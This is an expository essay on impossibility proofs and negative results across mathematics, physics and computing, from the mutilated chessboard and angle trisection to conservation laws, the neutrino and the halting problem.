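# Impossibility and Negative Results in Science: Why They Matter and Why They Are Hard to Prove

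## What an impossibility result says

An impossibility result is a proof that no object or method of a stated kind can do a stated thing. Ancient Greek mathematicians, for example, proved that no fraction equals the square root of two. Later results in other fields show that no machine can do work forever without a supply of energy, and that no computer program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. Scientists also speak of negative results in the laboratory, when they look for an effect in an experiment and do not find it. Both kinds of result help researchers decide which efforts to give up or redirect. Both are also hard to establish, for reasons that a small puzzle can illustrate.

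### A board that dominoes cannot cover

Cutting two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard leaves 62 squares. A domino covers two neighbouring squares, so 31 dominoes have exactly the right area. In 1946, the philosopher Max Black asked whether they can cover the board without overlapping or sticking out over the edge. Everyone who tries it with real dominoes gets stuck.

The mathematicians Ardila and Stanley give the usual proof in *Tilings*, which uses the colours of the squares. Neighbouring squares differ in colour, so each domino covers one black square and one white square, and 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. But opposite corners of a chessboard have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, which 31 dominoes cannot cover.

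This argument applies to every way of placing the dominoes, so it shows that the covering is impossible, not just that nobody has managed it. The intact board has 12,988,816 coverings, so a person who had failed a thousand times with the damaged one might reasonably suspect bad luck. Even leading mathematicians have wrongly taken long failure as a sign of impossibility. The school method of multiplying two numbers takes four times the work when the numbers have twice as many digits, and around 1960 Andrei Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do fundamentally better. Anatoly Karatsuba, who attended his seminar, soon found one that does.

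Unequal numbers of black and white squares prove that dominoes cannot cover a board, but equal numbers do not settle whether a covering exists. If one black square and one white square are missing, Ardila and Stanley show that dominoes can always cover the rest. They draw a closed path that visits every square of the board once, then lay dominoes end to end along it, skipping the holes. If two squares of each colour are missing, a covering may not exist, because the missing squares can include both neighbours of a corner square, which no domino can then cover.

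Finding the argument also took an idea, because the rules of the puzzle do not mention colour. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, made this point in his memo *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures* (1964). He observed that the puzzle is easy to write down in formal logic but that the counting argument does not carry over readily, and he guessed that the problem would be very difficult for theorem-proving programs.

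### Why "no" takes more work than "yes"

The statement "there is no x with property P" is equivalent to "every x lacks property P". In symbols:

$$\neg\exists x\,P(x)\iff\forall x\,\neg P(x)$$

For the chessboard, x stands for any arrangement of 31 dominoes and P for the property of covering the board. Someone who believes that a covering exists needs to produce only one, which anyone can check by looking, but someone who denies it has to rule out every arrangement, including those that nobody has tried.

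A single example can likewise destroy a negative claim that has stood for centuries. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that no fifth power is the sum of fewer than five other fifth powers (of positive whole numbers). In 1966 a computer search turned up this:

$$27^5+84^5+110^5+133^5=144^5$$

The equation ended the matter, although it offered no hint of why Euler's guess fails.

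Dominoes can be arranged on a chessboard in only finitely many ways, so a computer could in principle check them all. No search can check every geometrical construction or computer program, because there are infinitely many. The prover has to find a feature that all the candidates share and that rules out success, or assume that a successful candidate exists and derive a contradiction.

An impossibility proof can easily go wrong by describing the candidates too narrowly. A recent article in *Frontiers of Computer Science* claimed to prove that no algorithm for the logic problem SAT can do much better than trying every possibility. Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the argument falls far short of a proof because it makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. In effect, the article excluded some methods without showing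 that they fail.

### Four kinds of negative claim

People use the word "impossible" loosely. Quanta Magazine's *When Math Gets Impossibly Hard* distinguishes what physics or mathematics forbids from what is improbable (two shuffled decks in the same order) or impractical (copying out the Library of Congress by hand). Four kinds of negative claim matter most for research, and they rest on different assumptions.

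The proof of a mathematical impossibility, such as that of the domino covering, depends only on definitions, axioms and the rules of logic. Given those, no skill or luck can get around the result, and no later discovery about nature can overturn it. However, the theorem applies only to the objects in the definitions, and whether real dominoes and boards match them is a separate question.

A no-go theorem is an impossibility result in physics, and it also needs assumptions about the world. One such limit is that no body with mass can reach the speed of light. In Einstein's special relativity, the energy needed to accelerate a body grows without bound as its speed approaches that of light, so no finite amount of fuel is enough. *The limits of science* (2025) calls this a "hard limit", as opposed to the human limits that better resources or ideas remove, and says that the best current physics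 still confirms it. The conclusion is only as secure as the theory behind it, though, and assumptions in physics can slip in unnoticed. In *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?*, the computer scientist Richard Lipton (2009) recalls a supposed proof that no chemical rocket could reach orbit, from an early twentieth-century paper whose reference he had lost. By his account, the paper's laws of physics were correct and its figures for chemical energy were reasonable, but its author had assumed, without saying so, that the rocket's mass was constant, when a rocket gets lighter as it burns its fuel.

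A lower bound applies to a task that is possible, and it shows that every method of a stated kind needs at least a certain amount of time or another resource. For example, suppose that a method for sorting a list of n different items can learn about their order only by comparing two of them at a time. The items can stand in n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 different orders, and the method must tell all of these apart. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2<sup>k</sup> orders. Hence 2<sup>k</sup> must be at least n!, which makes k at least roughly n log₂ n when n is large. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, which is more than 2<sup>21</sup>, so 21 comparisons are not always enough for such a method. The bound depends on what counts as a step, which here is a comparison. A reader of Lipton's essay remarked that computer scientists responded to the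 bound by looking for ways to sort without comparisons. A clerk sorts this way when putting dated letters into pigeonholes, one for each day of the year.

A null result comes from a test that looked for an effect and did not find it. Treating it as evidence against the effect assumes that the test would have detected the effect if it were there. If an instrument that can detect a change of one part in a thousand detects none, that is evidence against larger changes, but smaller ones remain possible. A thousand failed attempts at the domino puzzle are also a null result. How strongly they suggest that no covering exists depends on how likely the players were to find one if it did, and nobody could have judged that well before the proof.

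### The list of permitted means

All the proofs above assume a fixed list of what a solver may do. For instance, dominoes must stay whole, and the sorter may only compare items. An impossibility result is always relative to such a list, and people who quote the result without the list claim more than anyone has proved. If one domino is sawn in half, the halves can be placed on two squares next to the missing corners, and the other thirty dominoes can cover the rest of the board.

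Lipton builds his essay on this point. He thinks the key question about any impossibility proof is whether it lists everything that is allowed. His best example is the trisection of angles. Greek geometers wanted to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler, but in 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no construction with these tools works for every angle. Lipton calls the proof "rock-solid", but a ruler with two marks on it is enough to trisect any angle.

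The method goes back to Archimedes. Let the angle have its corner at O, and draw a circle around O whose radius equals the distance between the two marks on the ruler. The arms of the angle meet the circle at A and B. Extend the line AO beyond O. Keeping the ruler's edge on B, slide and turn the ruler until one mark lies on the extended line, at a point D, and the other lies on the circle, at a point C between D and B. The angle at D is one third of the original angle.

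To see why, let θ be the angle at D. Because CD and CO both equal r, the angle at O in triangle DCO is also θ. Angle OCB is an exterior angle of this triangle, so it equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles, which is 2θ. Since OC and OB are also equal, the angle at B is 2θ. Finally, AOB is an exterior angle of triangle DOB, so it equals θ + 2θ = 3θ.

None of this contradicts Wantzel's theorem, because his list of steps does not include sliding a marked ruler until two conditions hold at once. A loophole is a way around an impossibility result that exists because one of the result's assumptions fails, and adversaries in cryptography have every reason to look for loopholes. Lipton's example is the scheme that Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard proposed in 1984 for exchanging secret keys by sending single particles of light. Its security proof rests on quantum mechanics, but some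 real light sources occasionally emit several particles instead of one, which allows an attack that the proof did not cover.

Lipton concludes from cases like these that there are "very few meaningful negative results", which seems too strong. His examples show that a correct theorem can be a poor guide to a practical question when its list of permitted methods omits something people can actually do, so there is reason to check the list before abandoning a project. But the theorem remains just as informative about the methods it covers. Nobody needs to keep trying with the unmarked ruler, and Lipton himself says that such proofs at least show where to attack a problem, because if no method of kind X works, people should look carefully outside X.

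### Terms from computing

In computer science, the permitted means are algorithms. An algorithm is a finite list of unambiguous instructions that a machine can carry out step by step, such as the school procedure for long multiplication. Its running time is the number of elementary steps it takes, as a function of input size.

How fast that function grows usually matters more than the speed of the machine. Noson Yanofsky, writing in American Scientist (2016), gives the example of a salesperson who wants the shortest route through a number of cities. For ten cities, an algorithm that checks every order must examine 3,628,800 routes, which takes a few seconds at a million routes per second. For a hundred cities, the same algorithm would need about 2.9 × 10<sup>142</sup> centuries. These times apply to one algorithm and are not a lower bound for the problem, since cleverer methods avoid checking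 most of the routes.

Inputs of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty. Someone looking for a name in an unsorted list of a thousand may find it at once or only at the end. The worst case is the hardest input of a given size, here a list with the name in last place. Theorists usually measure algorithms by their worst case, but a worst-case result does not show how hard typical inputs are.

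A reduction turns every case of one problem into a case of another, so the second is at least as hard as the first. For example, domino puzzles on boards of any shape reduce to a problem about networks. *Tiling with Squares and Packing Dominos in Polynomial Time* (2020) describes how to draw a point for every square and a line between any two neighbouring squares, then look for the largest set of lines that share no point. If the set touches every point, its lines show where the dominoes go. Fast algorithms exist for the network problem, so the reduction gives a fast one for dominoes. Reductions can also show that a problem is impossible to solve, because if the first problem is impossible, so is the second. Yanofsky compares this to climbing stairs, where anyone who is out of breath after four flights will be out of breath after five.

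P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm always solves within a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. One example is deciding whether dominoes can cover a given board. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate, a piece of evidence that an algorithm can check within such a bound. Deciding whether straight bars of three squares can cover a board that may have holes is in NP, because a finished covering is easy to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that always decides within such a bound whether a covering exists. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether the two classes are the same is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

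3-SAT is the standard example of a problem in NP. Its input is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables. Each condition involves at most three variables and requires at least one of them to have a specified value, as in "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The question is whether some choice of values meets all the conditions at once.

The damaged chessboard fits this form. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) describes a standard translation with one variable for each of the board's 108 pairs of neighbouring squares, true when a domino lies across the pair. The conditions require that exactly one of the variables for each square be true. A square with four neighbours has a four-part condition, "a or b or c or d", which an extra variable z splits into two shorter ones, "a or b or z" and "c or d or not z". The resulting list of conditions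 has no solution, for the same reason that no covering exists.

Every other problem in NP also reduces to 3-SAT, so theorists call it NP-complete. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT in time bounded by a fixed power of n would therefore show that every problem in NP is also in P. Trying every choice of values takes up to 2<sup>n</sup> attempts. Until October 2026, the best algorithms with a guaranteed running time needed about 1.307<sup>n</sup> steps. That month, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported, an OpenAI model found an algorithm whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). That time grows more slowly than c<sup>n</sup> for any fixed c above 1, but faster than any fixed power of n.

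## Proof by invariant: from geometry to conservation laws

The domino proof tracks the number of covered black squares minus the number of covered white ones. This difference is always 0, but covering the damaged board would require it to be 2 or −2. Such a quantity is called an invariant because no permitted step can change it, so any goal with a different value is unreachable. The method saves a lot of work because checking one step is enough to account for every possible sequence of steps.

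Leonhard Euler found another example after a Prussian mayor asked him in 1735 whether someone could walk around Königsberg, cross each of its seven bridges exactly once and finish at home. According to Quanta Magazine, Euler first replied that the question had little to do with mathematics. He then saw that a walker who enters a piece of land by one bridge has to leave it by another, so a round trip uses an even number of bridges at every piece of land. All four pieces of land in Königsberg had an odd number of bridges, so the walk was impossible. Unlike passing the colour count for dominoes, passing Euler's test guarantees a solution, provided that the bridges connect all parts of the town.

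The quantity can change, as long as each step changes it only in a limited way and reaching the goal requires a value that those changes never produce. Pierre Wantzel's theorem on trisecting angles is an example.

### Why ruler and compass cannot trisect every angle

The first step is to turn drawing into algebra. A construction starts with two points at distance 1, and every point of the plane has two coordinates. Straight lines then have first-degree equations and circles have second-degree equations. New points arise only where lines and circles cross, so finding their coordinates requires solving at most a quadratic equation. René Descartes recognised in the seventeenth century that ruler and compass therefore give only lengths that can be written with whole numbers, the four operations of arithmetic and square roots.

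The proof tracks the degree of a number, which is the highest power of x in the simplest equation with whole-number coefficients that the number satisfies. The fraction 3/4 has degree 1, because it satisfies 4x − 3 = 0. The square root of 2 has degree 2, and the cube root of 2 has degree 3. At the start of a construction, only fractions are available. Each step adds at most one new square root, which can at most double the highest degree among the available numbers. In *Why was Wantzel overlooked for a century?*, Lützen (2009) presents Wantzel's main theorem as the statement that every constructible length has a degree that is a power of 2 (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on).

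Now take an angle of 60°, which anyone can draw by constructing an equilateral triangle. Trisecting it would give an angle of 20°, and from that a length equal to cos 20°. Trigonometry supplies the identity cos 3θ = 4 cos³θ − 3 cos θ. With θ = 20° and x = cos 20°, the left side is cos 60° = 1/2, so

$$8x^3-6x-1=0$$

The degree of cos 20° is therefore 3, unless this equation factors into simpler ones. If it did, one factor would have degree 1, and some fraction would solve the equation. Substituting y = 2x gives y³ − 3y − 1 = 0, and a fraction in lowest terms can solve that only if its numerator and denominator both divide 1. The only candidates are 1 and −1, which make the left side −3 and 1, not 0. So the degree is 3, which is not a power of 2, and no construction with ruler and compass produces an angle of 20°.

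For the equation y³ − 3y − 1 = 0, a short argument replaces the general theorem. Suppose none of the numbers available so far solves it, and the next step adds a square root √d. If some new number a + b√d solved the equation, with a, b and d among the old numbers, then a − b√d would solve it too, because the terms with √d have to cancel on their own. The three solutions add to zero, since the equation has no y² term. The third solution would then be −2a, an old number, which contradicts the assumption. No step can therefore introduce a solution, so the absence of one is an invariant in the strict sense.

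Some angles can be trisected, including the right angle, because 30° is half of 60°. The theorem is only that no single procedure works for all angles, so one angle that can't be trisected is enough to prove it. The same reasoning shows that another Greek problem, constructing a cube with twice the volume of a given one, is impossible, because it requires the cube root of 2. Squaring the circle was not proved impossible until 1882, when Ferdinand von Lindemann showed that π solves no equation of this type and therefore has no degree.

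### A proof that few people noticed

Wantzel was still an engineering student in Paris when he published his proof in 1837, some two thousand years after Greek geometers had posed the question. It appeared in one of the leading mathematical journals of the time, yet for about a century hardly any history of mathematics mentioned it. Lützen considers several reasons, including that most mathematicians already believed trisection was impossible and some thought this had already been proved. Jean-Étienne Montucla had claimed as much in an influential history of 1758, although the proof he had in mind is invalid. Carl Friedrich Gauss had also stated in 1801, without proof, which regular polygons cannot be constructed with ruler and compass. They included the nine-sided polygon, which could be constructed if 120° could be trisected.

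Lützen gives most weight to a different reason, that mathematicians of the period took a problem as a request for a construction, so a proof that no construction exists did not look like an answer. The evidence is indirect but fairly strong. Gauss left out his proof for lack of space and said he mentioned the result to save others wasted effort. Paolo Ruffini got almost no response when he argued, from 1799 onwards, that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Niels Henrik Abel, who later proved that result, recommended asking first whether a solution exists, because that question always has an answer. By 1900 David Hilbert was counting impossibility proofs as full solutions of old problems.

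Wantzel's argument also had a gap. He showed that any equation sharing one solution with his final equation must share them all, and he concluded that the final equation could not be factored into simpler ones. But an equation such as (x² − 2)² = 0 has the first property and can still be factored. Julius Petersen filled the gap in 1877 with a few lines of algebra. He showed that if the final equation is a simpler one multiplied by itself several times, and its degree is a power of 2, then the simpler one's degree is also a power of 2, so the theorem still holds.

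### Perpetual motion as a forbidden goal

The Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris stopped examining trisections in 1775, decades before Wantzel's proof. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, explains that the same ban covered perpetual motion machines and, above all, attempts to square the circle. A paper by a valet of the Duke of Orléans prompted the ban. He made π equal to 256/81 by defining the square root of a quantity as one eighth of it. The Academy had received more than three hundred papers on the circle since 1686.

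The Academy imposed the ban without a proof. It cited work by James Gregory and Isaac Newton on a related problem about sectors of circles, but its other grounds were practical. Seventy years of corrections had failed to discourage people from submitting solutions, a false rumour of a large prize kept new ones coming, and the obsession had ruined families. The Academy had admitted in its yearbook for 1701 that geometers would long since have declared squaring the circle impossible if they had been willing to settle for strong plausibility. Mathematicians later proved two of the three banned goals impossible. The third, perpetual motion, concerns the physical world, so no theorem about numbers could settle it.

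A perpetual motion machine would run forever and do useful work without any supply of energy. Jenkins (2013), in *The mechanical career of Councillor Orffyreus, confidence man*, traces the idea to the Indian astronomer Bhāskara II, who in the twelfth century proposed a wheel that shifting weights would keep out of balance. After centuries of failure, some scholars began to use the impossibility of such machines as a premise. In the late sixteenth century, Simon Stevin used it to derive a correct law of statics. He imagined a closed loop of chain hanging over a wedge with two unequal slopes. If the chain slid, it would look the same after every movement, so it would slide forever. Stevin considered this absurd and concluded that the chain must be in balance. The part hanging below the wedge pulls equally on both sides, so the two parts on the slopes balance each other. If one slope is twice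 as long as the other, it carries twice as much chain, so a weight on it balances half that weight on the shorter slope.

Nobody yet knew which quantity stays constant when bodies move. Descartes proposed mass times speed, and Gottfried Leibniz proposed mass times the square of speed. The Dutch professor Willem 's Gravesande worked out that Descartes's choice would allow a machine to gain motion in every cycle. A body that falls from a height h reaches a speed proportional to √h, so a fall of four feet gives only twice the speed of a fall of one foot. A weight could descend four feet in four drops of one foot, giving up all its motion to the machine at each stop. If mass times speed were conserved, the machine would collect four units, one from each drop, but lifting the weight back to the top would take only two. With the square of speed, the four drops yield four units and the lift takes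 four, so there is no surplus.

At first 's Gravesande took this as an argument that perpetual motion was possible. He then dropped weights into soft clay and found that the depth of the dents grew in proportion to the height of the fall, and so to the square of the speed. In 1722 he withdrew the argument, but he went on defending a covered wheel built in Kassel by an inventor who called himself Orffyreus. The wheel was still turning rapidly after several weeks in a sealed room. Years later a maid revealed that members of the household had turned his wheels from an adjacent room. The sealed room had impressed competent observers, including Leibniz's circle, but it did not rule out a drive hidden in the supports.

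The modern form of the prohibition is the conservation of energy, which physicists established in the 1840s, partly through James Joule's measurements of how much heat a given amount of work produces. Energy is the invariant, and the permitted steps are all physical processes in an isolated system. A perpetual motion machine would deliver work in each cycle and still return to its initial state, so the total energy would have to grow.

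### Carnot's engine

Two decades before that law, the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* whether steam engines could be improved without limit. He noticed that an engine needs a cold body as well as a hot one, because it produces work as heat passes from the hot body to the cold one. He described an ideal engine in which a gas expands and contracts so gradually that every stage can also run backwards. Running this engine backwards uses the same amount of work that it delivers when run forwards, and returns the same amount of heat to the hot body.

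Suppose someone invents an engine that gets more work from the same heat than the ideal engine does, and uses it to drive the ideal engine backwards. The ideal engine puts all the heat back where it came from and needs only part of the better engine's work to do so. The pair can therefore repeat the cycle forever without fuel, producing surplus work each time. Carnot called such a creation of power "inadmissible" and concluded that no engine working between the same two temperatures can beat the ideal one, whether it uses steam, air or any other substance. In computer science terms, he had reduced perpetual motion to building a better engine, because anyone who could build the better engine could use it to make a perpetual motion machine.

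Carnot foresaw the objection that perpetual motion might be impossible with levers and weights but possible with heat or electricity. He answered that heat and electricity were probably forms of motion too. He also explicitly appealed to experience. Every attempt at perpetual motion had failed, and batteries, which some people had hoped would run forever, always deteriorated with use.

Carnot wrongly assumed, like most physicists of his day, that an engine passes on all the heat it receives, when it actually converts some of that heat into work. Rudolf Clausius repaired the argument in 1850 by showing that an engine more efficient than the ideal one could drive the ideal one in reverse, and together they would move heat from a cold body to a hot one with no other effect. Nobody has ever observed that either. Carnot's limit therefore still holds, but it rests on a different prohibition. In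 modern terms, the largest fraction of heat that an engine can turn into work is the difference between the two temperatures divided by the higher one, both measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 20 °C, that is about 21 per cent. Engineers can raise this limit by making the source hotter or the condenser colder, but not by changing the working substance.

Albert Einstein thought that his own theory had the same structure. Rosinger, in *Theories of Physics and Impossibilities*, collects two relevant passages. In the first, from 1919, Einstein contrasts theories that build up complicated phenomena from simple parts, such as the theory of gases as moving molecules, with "principle theories", which start from a general fact of experience and derive conditions that every process must satisfy. Thermodynamics starts from the fact that perpetual motion is impossible.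 In the second, he compares thermodynamics with relativity, which starts from the statement that there is no absolute motion. Einstein called this "a strong restriction for the conceivable laws of nature". It excludes, for example, every law that would allow a passenger in a closed, smoothly moving cabin to measure the cabin's speed.

The mathematician Edmund Whittaker called such principles "postulates of impotence". Crease (2007), in *No-way physics*, quotes his remark that such a postulate does not follow from any finite number of experiments and is "the assertion of a conviction" that all attempts will fail. Whittaker was right that no list of failures proves a universal claim, but physicists have traced the conviction that energy is conserved to a simpler one.

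### Energy conservation from symmetry in time

If gravity were weaker every Monday, a machine could pump water uphill on Mondays, let it run down through a turbine on Tuesdays, and gain energy each week. Energy conservation is therefore related to the laws of nature staying the same from day to day.

Emmy Noether turned this kind of observation into a general theorem, which Felix Klein presented to the scientific society in Göttingen in July 1918. *E. Noether's Discovery of the Deep Connection Between Symmetries and Conservation Laws* traces the work to a puzzle about energy in Einstein's new theory of gravity. Her theorem applies to systems whose laws follow from a single function called the Lagrangian, which for an ordinary particle is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy. Every continuous transformation that leaves these laws unchanged has a corresponding conserved quantity. Baez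 (2020), in *Noether's Theorem in a Nutshell*, lists the standard cases: shifts in time give conservation of energy, shifts in space give conservation of momentum, and rotations give conservation of angular momentum.

The derivation for energy is short. Let L be the Lagrangian of a particle with position x and speed v, and define its energy as

$$E=v\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}-L$$

which for an ordinary particle equals kinetic plus potential energy. Differentiating with respect to time and collecting terms gives

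$$\frac{dE}{dt}=v\left(\frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right)-\frac{\partial L}{\partial t}$$

The expression in brackets is zero, because setting it to zero is the particle's equation of motion (for an ordinary particle, Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration). Only the last term remains, which measures how the Lagrangian changes with time while position and speed stay the same. If the laws do not change with time, this term is also zero, and E is constant.

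In a paper submitted in December 1913, before Noether's theorem, Max Born wrote that a law like that of energy holds whenever one of the four coordinates of space and time does not appear explicitly in the basic function, as *Einstein's Physical Strategy, Energy Conservation, Symmetries, and Stability* (2016) documents. *Colloquium* (2019), a centenary review of the theorem, is therefore a little unfair to Noether's predecessors when it describes energy conservation before her work as more or less an empirical regularity. Her achievement was to generalize the link between such missing coordinates and conservation laws, and to prove its converse.

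The theorem is a mathematical result, as secure as Wantzel's. Applying it to the world requires two assumptions, that the laws have a Lagrangian and that they do not change with time. The second can fail on the largest scale. In an expanding universe the geometry of space changes, and light that crosses it loses energy without passing it to anything else. The effect is far too small to matter in a laboratory, where physicists have used energy conservation to infer what their instruments miss.

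### Missing energy in beta decay

The rule was seriously challenged in the 1920s. In beta decay, an atomic nucleus turns into another and emits an electron. If nothing else comes out, the electron should carry away the whole difference in energy between the two nuclei, and so have practically the same energy every time. But James Chadwick had found in 1914 that the electrons have a range of energies up to a maximum. One possible explanation was that they all started with the maximum and lost some of it on the way to the detector. Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested this in 1927 by enclosing a radioactive sample in a device that measured all the heat it gave off, including any energy the electrons lost to the surrounding material. The average heat per decay was only about a third of the maximum electron energy.

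Niels Bohr was ready to give up the conservation of energy in beta decay, but Wolfgang Pauli preferred to keep it. In a letter of December 1930, Pauli suggested that the nucleus also emits a light, electrically neutral particle, now called the neutrino, which shares the energy with the electron and escapes undetected.

Pauli's proposal had support beyond its ability to save energy conservation. Without that support it would have been suspect, since inventing an invisible object could save almost any law from almost any measurement. Angular momentum also failed to balance without the particle, so it had to carry a definite amount of spin. In 1933 Ellis and Nevill Mott compared two chains of decays that lead from the same nucleus to the same end product. The energy totals agreed if each beta decay was counted as releasing the maximum electron energy, as expected if something unseen carries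 away whatever energy the electron does not. A year later Enrico Fermi built a theory around the neutrino that explained the spread of electron energies, and Bohr accepted conservation in 1936.

Physicists did not detect the neutrino until 1956, twenty-six years after the rule that energy cannot be created or destroyed led Wolfgang Pauli to propose it. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines placed tanks of water and liquid scintillator, which gives off light when radiation passes through it, near a nuclear reactor in South Carolina. Occasionally a neutrino from the reactor (strictly, an antineutrino) turns a proton in the water into a neutron and a positron. The positron causes a flash, and the capture of the neutron causes another a few microseconds later. Cowan and Reines recorded about three such pairs of flashes an hour, and the signal depended on whether the reactor was running.

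### A conservation law that failed

In the same year, another conservation law came into doubt. Parity, which is either +1 or −1, describes what mirror reflection does to a quantum state. If the laws of nature are the same in a mirror, no process can change the total parity. (Noether's theorem does not cover reflections, which are not continuous, but quantum mechanics provides a similar link between symmetry and conservation.) Physicists had relied on this invariant for decades, but it left them with a puzzle about two unstable particles, then called tau and theta, that had the same mass and lifetime. One decayed into three particles with total parity −1, the other into two with total parity +1. If parity was conserved, they could not be the same particle.

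Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang reviewed the evidence and found good tests of parity for electromagnetism and for the strong force that holds nuclei together, but none for the weak interaction, which causes beta decay. Physicists had done many beta decay experiments, but none had measured a quantity that would differ in a mirror image of the experiment.

Chien-Shiung Wu and a team at the National Bureau of Standards in Washington made such a measurement within months. They cooled radioactive cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, used a magnetic field to line up the spins of its nuclei, and counted the electrons emitted along the spin direction and against it. In an upright mirror beside a spinning top, the top turns the other way while up remains up. If electrons favored one direction relative to the spin, they would therefore favor the opposite direction in the mirror,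 so mirror-symmetric laws require equal numbers in both directions. In the experiment, most electrons came out against the spin direction. The imbalance reversed when the team reversed the field, and it faded as the cobalt warmed and the spins fell out of line, so a lopsided detector could not explain it. Parity is not conserved in weak interactions, and tau and theta are one particle, now called the kaon.

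Pauli, who had been right to trust energy conservation, wrote to a colleague in January 1957 that he would bet a large sum on a symmetric result. His confidence did not rest on a direct test in weak interactions in either case. By the standard that Lee and Yang applied to parity, Bohr's doubts about energy conservation had been reasonable too. A conservation law is an impossibility claim that rests on evidence, and the evidence may not cover every case the law does. As with other no-go theorems in physics, the mathematics can be flawless while an assumption about nature is wrong. The gap in Wantzel's proof was a different kind of weakness, because Petersen could fix it with algebra alone, whereas Wu needed an experiment to find out which way the electrons would go.

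## Undecidability: questions no algorithm can answer in general

Wantzel's proof follows a quantity through every permitted step, but proofs about the limits of algorithms usually work more like Carnot's argument about engines. They suppose that the forbidden thing exists, connect it to something else and derive an absurdity. The best-known example proves that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Programmers would like such an algorithm because, from outside, a program stuck in a loop looks the same as one that needs another hour. Mathematicians call a yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly for all of them.

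### The halting problem

A decider must determine correctly, in finite time, whether a program halts. Running the program is not enough, because although the record of a run that halts proves that it does, a person watching a program that never halts never gets an answer.

The proof uses the fact that a program is text, so one program can take another program, or itself, as input.

1. Suppose that a decider exists. Given a program p and an input x, it always stops and correctly answers whether p halts on x.
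2. Use the decider as a part of a new program q. Given the text of any program p, q asks the decider whether p halts when its input is its own text. If the answer is yes, q goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, q stops at once.
3. Run q on its own text. If the decider answers that q halts, q loops forever. If it answers that q runs forever, q stops. The decider is wrong either way, which contradicts the first step.

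This is a diagonal argument. It can be pictured as a table with a row for every program and a column for every program text used as input, where each cell records whether that program halts on that text. The program q reverses the entries on the diagonal, so its row would differ from the first row in the first column, from the second row in the second column, and so on. Its row would be missing from a table that was supposed to contain every program. Georg Cantor had used the same method in the nineteenth century to show that no list contains every real number.

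Textbooks usually credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to a paper Alan Turing published in 1936. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that neither the problem nor the familiar proof appears there. Turing's machines were meant to print digits forever rather than halt. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar proof in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. But Turing did prove that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever print a given symbol, and a halting question can be turned into a printing question by making the program print a special symbol just before it stops. Hamkins and Nenu therefore accept that he "essentially proved" the result.

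*On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* uses a slightly different diagonal argument. Turing supposed that some test could pick out the machines that print infinitely many digits. A machine H could then go through all machines in order, keep those that pass, and copy the first digit of the first one, the second digit of the second one, and so on. H would never get stuck on another machine, so it should pass the test itself. But when H reaches its own place in the list, it has to work out its own digits up to the one it is about to write and then copy that one, so it never finds the digit. Turing knew that swapping the 0s and 1s gives a quicker proof, but he worried that it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong".

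A theorem about all algorithms also needs a definition of an algorithm, and if the definition is too narrow, the theorem will miss some of them. Turing based his on what a person does when calculating on squared paper. The person uses a limited number of symbols, sees a limited number of squares at a time and has a limited number of "states of mind", so a simple machine can imitate every step. He admitted that arguments of this sort are appeals to intuition. The better evidence is that Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Turing independently proposed different definitions that all turned out to be equivalent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* recounts. No programming language since then can compute anything that these definitions exclude. Neither can quantum computers, because an ordinary computer can imitate them, although perhaps very slowly.

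### Gödel's theorem

A similar limit applies to proofs. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check whether a text is a proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if it proves one or the other for every statement in its language. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it in 1936, any consistent formal system that can express a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete.

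Gödel's proof, published in 1931, before Turing's paper, constructs a statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof in the system". The halting problem gives a shorter proof, once arithmetic can describe programs. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem via undecidability of the halting problem* outlines how to describe them. A single large number encodes the whole record of a program's run, and a formula built from addition, multiplication and comparison is true of that number exactly when the record is correct and ends with the program halting. The claim that a program halts then becomes the claim that a number with a certain arithmetical property exists.

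Suppose that a formal system is complete and proves only true statements about arithmetic. A computer could then test whether a program halts by going through all texts in order of length and checking whether each is a proof that the program halts or a proof that it runs forever. Because the system is complete, the search eventually finds one of these proofs, and because the system proves only truths, the proof is right. The search would therefore decide the halting problem, so no such system exists.

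Scott Aaronson teaches the theorem this way, but he notes in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* that the argument proves slightly less than Rosser's version, because a system can be consistent and still prove falsehoods. He closes the gap with an easier task than deciding whether a program halts. Given a program that may answer yes, answer no or run forever, a guesser must always stop, and it must predict the program's answer if there is one. If the program runs forever, the guesser may give either answer. No algorithm can do this, because a guesser could be used to build a program that predicts what a given program answers about its own text and then gives the opposite answer. Run on its own text, the new program would always stop, so the guesser would have to predict its answer correctly, but that answer would be the opposite of the prediction.

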